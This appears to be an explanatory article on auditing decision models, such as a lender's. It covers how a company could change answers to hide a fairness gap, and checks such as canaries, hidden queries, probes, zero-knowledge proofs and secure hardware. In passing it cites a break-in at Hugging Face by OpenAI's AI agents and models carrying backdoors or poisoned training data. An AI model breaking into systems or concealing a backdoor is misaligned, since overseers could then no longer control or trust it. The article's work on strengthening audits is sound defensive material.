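Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues tested four types of model, with 500 combinations of settings, on three data sets. The auditor queried a random 10% of each data set. Models that could fit more arbitrary patterns left a wider range of possible gaps, and on two data sets the most flexible ones came close to the theoretical maximum. The models that predicted new cases best were mostly easy to audit. However, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model type and data set, a company could choose the hardest model to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy.

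Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased model a company could switch to if it had to use logistic regression or a small neural network. The gap always widened by less than their formula allows. With logistic regression on the COMPAS criminal records, audits of more than about 50 queries left the company very little room to widen the gap. But COMPAS may be an unusually easy case, because none of the models in the 2024 study could fit arbitrary answers well on it.

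In these experiments, the company can only retrain a model of a known type. But a company can also override individual answers, and the system can then produce any pattern of answers, even if the model inside it is a simple formula. The more reassuring results therefore apply only if the auditor can verify that the declared model makes every decision.

The theorems also concern a single audit. A gap of 0.8 would be obvious in a new random sample of a few dozen applicants, if the company answered honestly.

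### Canaries

A company that knows it is under audit may change its answers. Godinot and colleagues, in the 2026 paper that cites Meta's Ad Library, calculate the minimum number of changes:

changes needed = (true gap − accepted gap) × number of queries in the smaller group

If an auditor splits 400 queries equally between two groups, a company can hide 0.01 of the gap for every two answers it changes. The lender's true gap is 0.25, so it has to change 30 answers to satisfy an auditor who accepts a gap of up to 0.1. It has to change only 12 if 80 of the 400 queries concern group B, in line with B's share of applications.

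The auditor can catch some of these changes with canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. For the lender, they could be applicants who have shown the auditor their decision letters. If the company changes m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries,

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

The effectiveness q is the probability that the company can't recognise a canary and so can't take care to answer it truthfully. If q is 0.8, five canaries have only about a 2% chance of detecting two changes in 400 answers. For an 80% chance, the auditor would need about 400 canaries, as many as there are queries.

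Larger changes are easier to catch:

| Lender's audit of 400 queries | Answers changed | Detected with 5 canaries | Detected with 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as applications | 12 | 11% | 70% |
| Half from each group | 30 | 27% | 95% |

The auditor can improve these odds by choosing canaries from the answers the lender has reason to change. The lender can narrow its gap only by turning rejections in B into approvals or approvals in A into rejections. In the equally split audit, about 250 of the 400 true answers are rejections in B or approvals in A. Drawing all five canaries from these raises the chance of detection from 27% to 40%.

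### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that prevents the company from tailoring its answers to a known audit set:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large list of candidate cases.
2. The company records its model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole table, so it can't change an answer later without detection.
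3. The auditor picks a random audit set from the list and reads only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts a row of numbers with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies the encrypted row by its table of answers without being able to decrypt the row. The auditor then decrypts the result and gets only the answer it wanted. Reading from a 128-kilobyte table, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond.

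The researchers estimated detection rates for a company that wants to hide half of its gap. They used credit card default records, the COMPAS dataset, and HateDay, a collection of social media posts for detecting hate speech. The table gives the rates for 50 canaries with an effectiveness of 0.8.

| Data set and grouping | True gap | Smaller group's share | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
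| Credit card default, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card default, education | 0.044 | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| Credit card default, marriage | 0.009 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| Credit card default, age | 0.027 | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

With five canaries, the rates for hidden queries range from 0.3% on HateDay to 21% on COMPAS by race.

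The HateDay result is poor because the gap and the smaller group's share of the list are both small. The share of answers that the company has to change is roughly the amount of the gap it removes multiplied by the smaller group's share of the list. Removing the entire gap takes 26 changes among 36,450 answers. An auditor can't choose the size of the gap, but can put more members of the smaller group on the list.

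### Does the theorem prove that hiding works?

Godinot and colleagues prove that a dishonest company can pass their audit with a chosen probability by changing a certain number of answers. But a company might pass just as often with fewer changes, so the theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that the protocol forces the company to change many more answers. For that, they would have to show that no smaller number is enough.

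The higher detection rates in the table also depend on how much of the gap the company is assumed to remove. A company that can't see the audit set has to bring the gap on the whole list below the accepted limit by a safety margin, in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample. In all seven settings, the theorem's margin is larger than the limit, so the company would need a gap below zero. The researchers instead assume that it removes the whole gap, whereas in the ordinary audit they assume it removes only half. The company therefore changes twice the share of its answers under the new protocol, which accounts for the roughly doubled detection rates.

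A real company would probably take a smaller margin. For COMPAS by race, a standard estimate of sampling error suggests that about 95 changes, rather than the 156 the researchers assume, would be enough to pass 80% of the time. Fifty canaries would then detect the manipulation about 75% of the time, compared with 68% in the ordinary audit and 90% in the table.

A longer candidate list doesn't solve this. The company has to change more answers, but the share of answers changed stays about the same, and a canary's chance of exposing the company depends on that share.

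The protocol also lets the auditor look for canaries after the company has committed to its answers, for example by asking people on the list for their decision letters. The company can't give special treatment to canaries that nobody has chosen yet.

### What does more access to the model add?

An auditor without canaries might ask for more than the model's decisions. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested what this adds in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The false response reverses the decision but has a similar level of confidence. The auditor trains a neural network, called a probe, to tell false responses from honest ones.

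The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the auditor sees | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decision only | about 0.50 |
| Also the model's score | about 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer | about 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | about 0.64 |
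| Also the first hidden layer | about 0.69 |

A hidden layer is a set of values that the network computes between its input and output. The first hidden layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard, so the auditor can notice that the values don't match the application. Detection improved with more queries, up to about 100 per model, but only when the auditor could see more than the decisions.

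The simulated developer reported genuine internal values for the wrong input. A developer who fabricated values to match the right input might be harder to catch. With an average of 0.69, detection is also far from reliable and would produce many false accusations if most responses were honest. Canaries are more direct, because a single confirmed mismatch is evidence of a false answer even when the auditor sees only decisions.

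Access to the model's internals mattered much less for measuring the demographic parity gap. It reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03 across 1,650 other classifiers, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The classifiers had only five inputs and synthetic training data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's model.

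Companies often resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal and colleagues describe the restrictions on the only outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

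### Proving which model made a decision

An auditor can use cryptography to check a model without seeing it. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model but doesn't reveal it. For each decision, the lender can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives this output for this application. The proof reveals nothing else about the model.

To build the proof, the lender's software writes the model's calculations as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. It must then show that it has intermediate values that satisfy every equation. The checker sends random challenges that a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass, so it doesn't have to repeat the calculation. With a common technique called sumcheck, for example, it can check a sum of a billion terms in about 30 rounds.

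The proof is quick to check but slow to produce, especially for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. In a test reported in *zkComposer* (2026), a proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long as generating the response. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs, and concludes that the proofs still require research and development.

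Methods that require less computation also check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to all of a model's intermediate values, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds, whereas a full proof took 388 seconds to produce. The scheme's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof, and it discloses the weights along the path.

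Lending models are usually much smaller than language models, and full proofs are already practical for some of them. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a system that connects a fairness audit to the decisions customers actually receive:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the model meets a fairness limit on a set of test data.
2. As the lender answers applications, each applicant gives the auditor a fingerprint of the exchange, so the lender can't rewrite it later.
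3. The auditor picks a random sample of these exchanges, and the lender proves that the committed model produced the answers.
4. The lender proves that its decisions on the real applications also meet the fairness limit.

Each applicant waits about 0.23 seconds. The later audit averages about 0.005 seconds per application for logistic regression and 9.7 seconds for a network with 42.5 million parameters. At those rates, auditing the lender's 10,000 monthly applications would take about a minute for logistic regression and 27 hours for the network.

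The number of proofs in step 3 doesn't have to grow with the number of applications. If the lender secretly used the manipulated model, 8% of its decisions would differ from the committed model's. The auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such decision among 36 random exchanges, whether the lender handled 10,000 applications or a million. But if the lender changed only two decisions in 10,000, the auditor would have less than a 1% chance of finding one in a sample of that size. Applicants who suspected a false decision could ask for their own proof.

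### Commit first, then choose the test data

Proof that a model passed a test on particular data doesn't show that it will do well on new applicants. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that a company that knows the test data in advance can obtain a valid certificate for a model that performs badly on new data.

They examined nine published certification schemes and judged three resistant to this problem, three vulnerable, and three vulnerable if the auditor used public data. Only two of the nine, including one by Franzese and colleagues, keep checking after deployment.

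The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws new test cases. The company then proves how the committed model performs on those cases. The same order protected the random samples in the previous section.

This procedure can certify a model's true error rate, not just its error rate on the test cases. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t. The auditor accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ and can then rule out a true rate above t + 2δ. With n test cases, the chance of wrongly passing or failing a model is at most

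2 × e^(−2nδ²)

Luck and colleagues give two examples in which this chance stays below 0.1%. The auditor uses 10,000 cases with δ at 2 percentage points in one, and 40,000 cases with δ at 1 point in the other.

For the lender, the auditor has to certify the error rate for group B separately, because the manipulation leaves the overall rate at 20%. With t at 20% and δ at 5 points, about 1,520 cases from B are enough to reject a model whose error rate for B is 30%. The auditor must know whether the borrower repaid in each of these cases, but Luck and colleagues also apply the method to demographic parity, which can be measured without repayment outcomes.

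The auditor can't keep using the same cases, because a company that has learned much of the test set can prepare its next model for it.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects programs and data even from the computer's operating system. The processor measures what is loaded into the environment, usually by computing a cryptographic fingerprint, and signs a report of the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote auditor can compare the fingerprint with that of the approved model and software.

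*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the whole audit this way. The auditor and the company load the model, the test program and the data into the protected area, run the tests there and publish the signed results in a public registry. Users can then check that they are using the audited model.

Secure hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints. If the lender withdraws a faulty model but its fingerprint is still on the list, the check would still approve it.

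### What remains unproved about the data?

A proof covers only the calculation written into it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) considers a bank that must show that its credit scores come from an approved model. The proof links each score to the committed model and an approved set of inputs. The auditor still needs separate evidence to establish where the inputs came from, whether the bank deployed the system correctly and whether the proved statement matches the regulator's requirements.

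For example, if the proof covers the score but not the cut-off, an insider could raise the cut-off for group B and every proof would still be valid. A proof would also be valid if the model already contained a backdoor or had been trained on poisoned data when the lender committed to it.

The lender could also give the approved model false information, such as a lower income for some applicants in B. The fingerprints that applicants provide in the system by Franzese and colleagues can expose this, because the altered file would no longer match its fingerprint. But they cover only what applicants submit themselves, so if the lender adds a credit history from another company, the auditor has to check it with that company.
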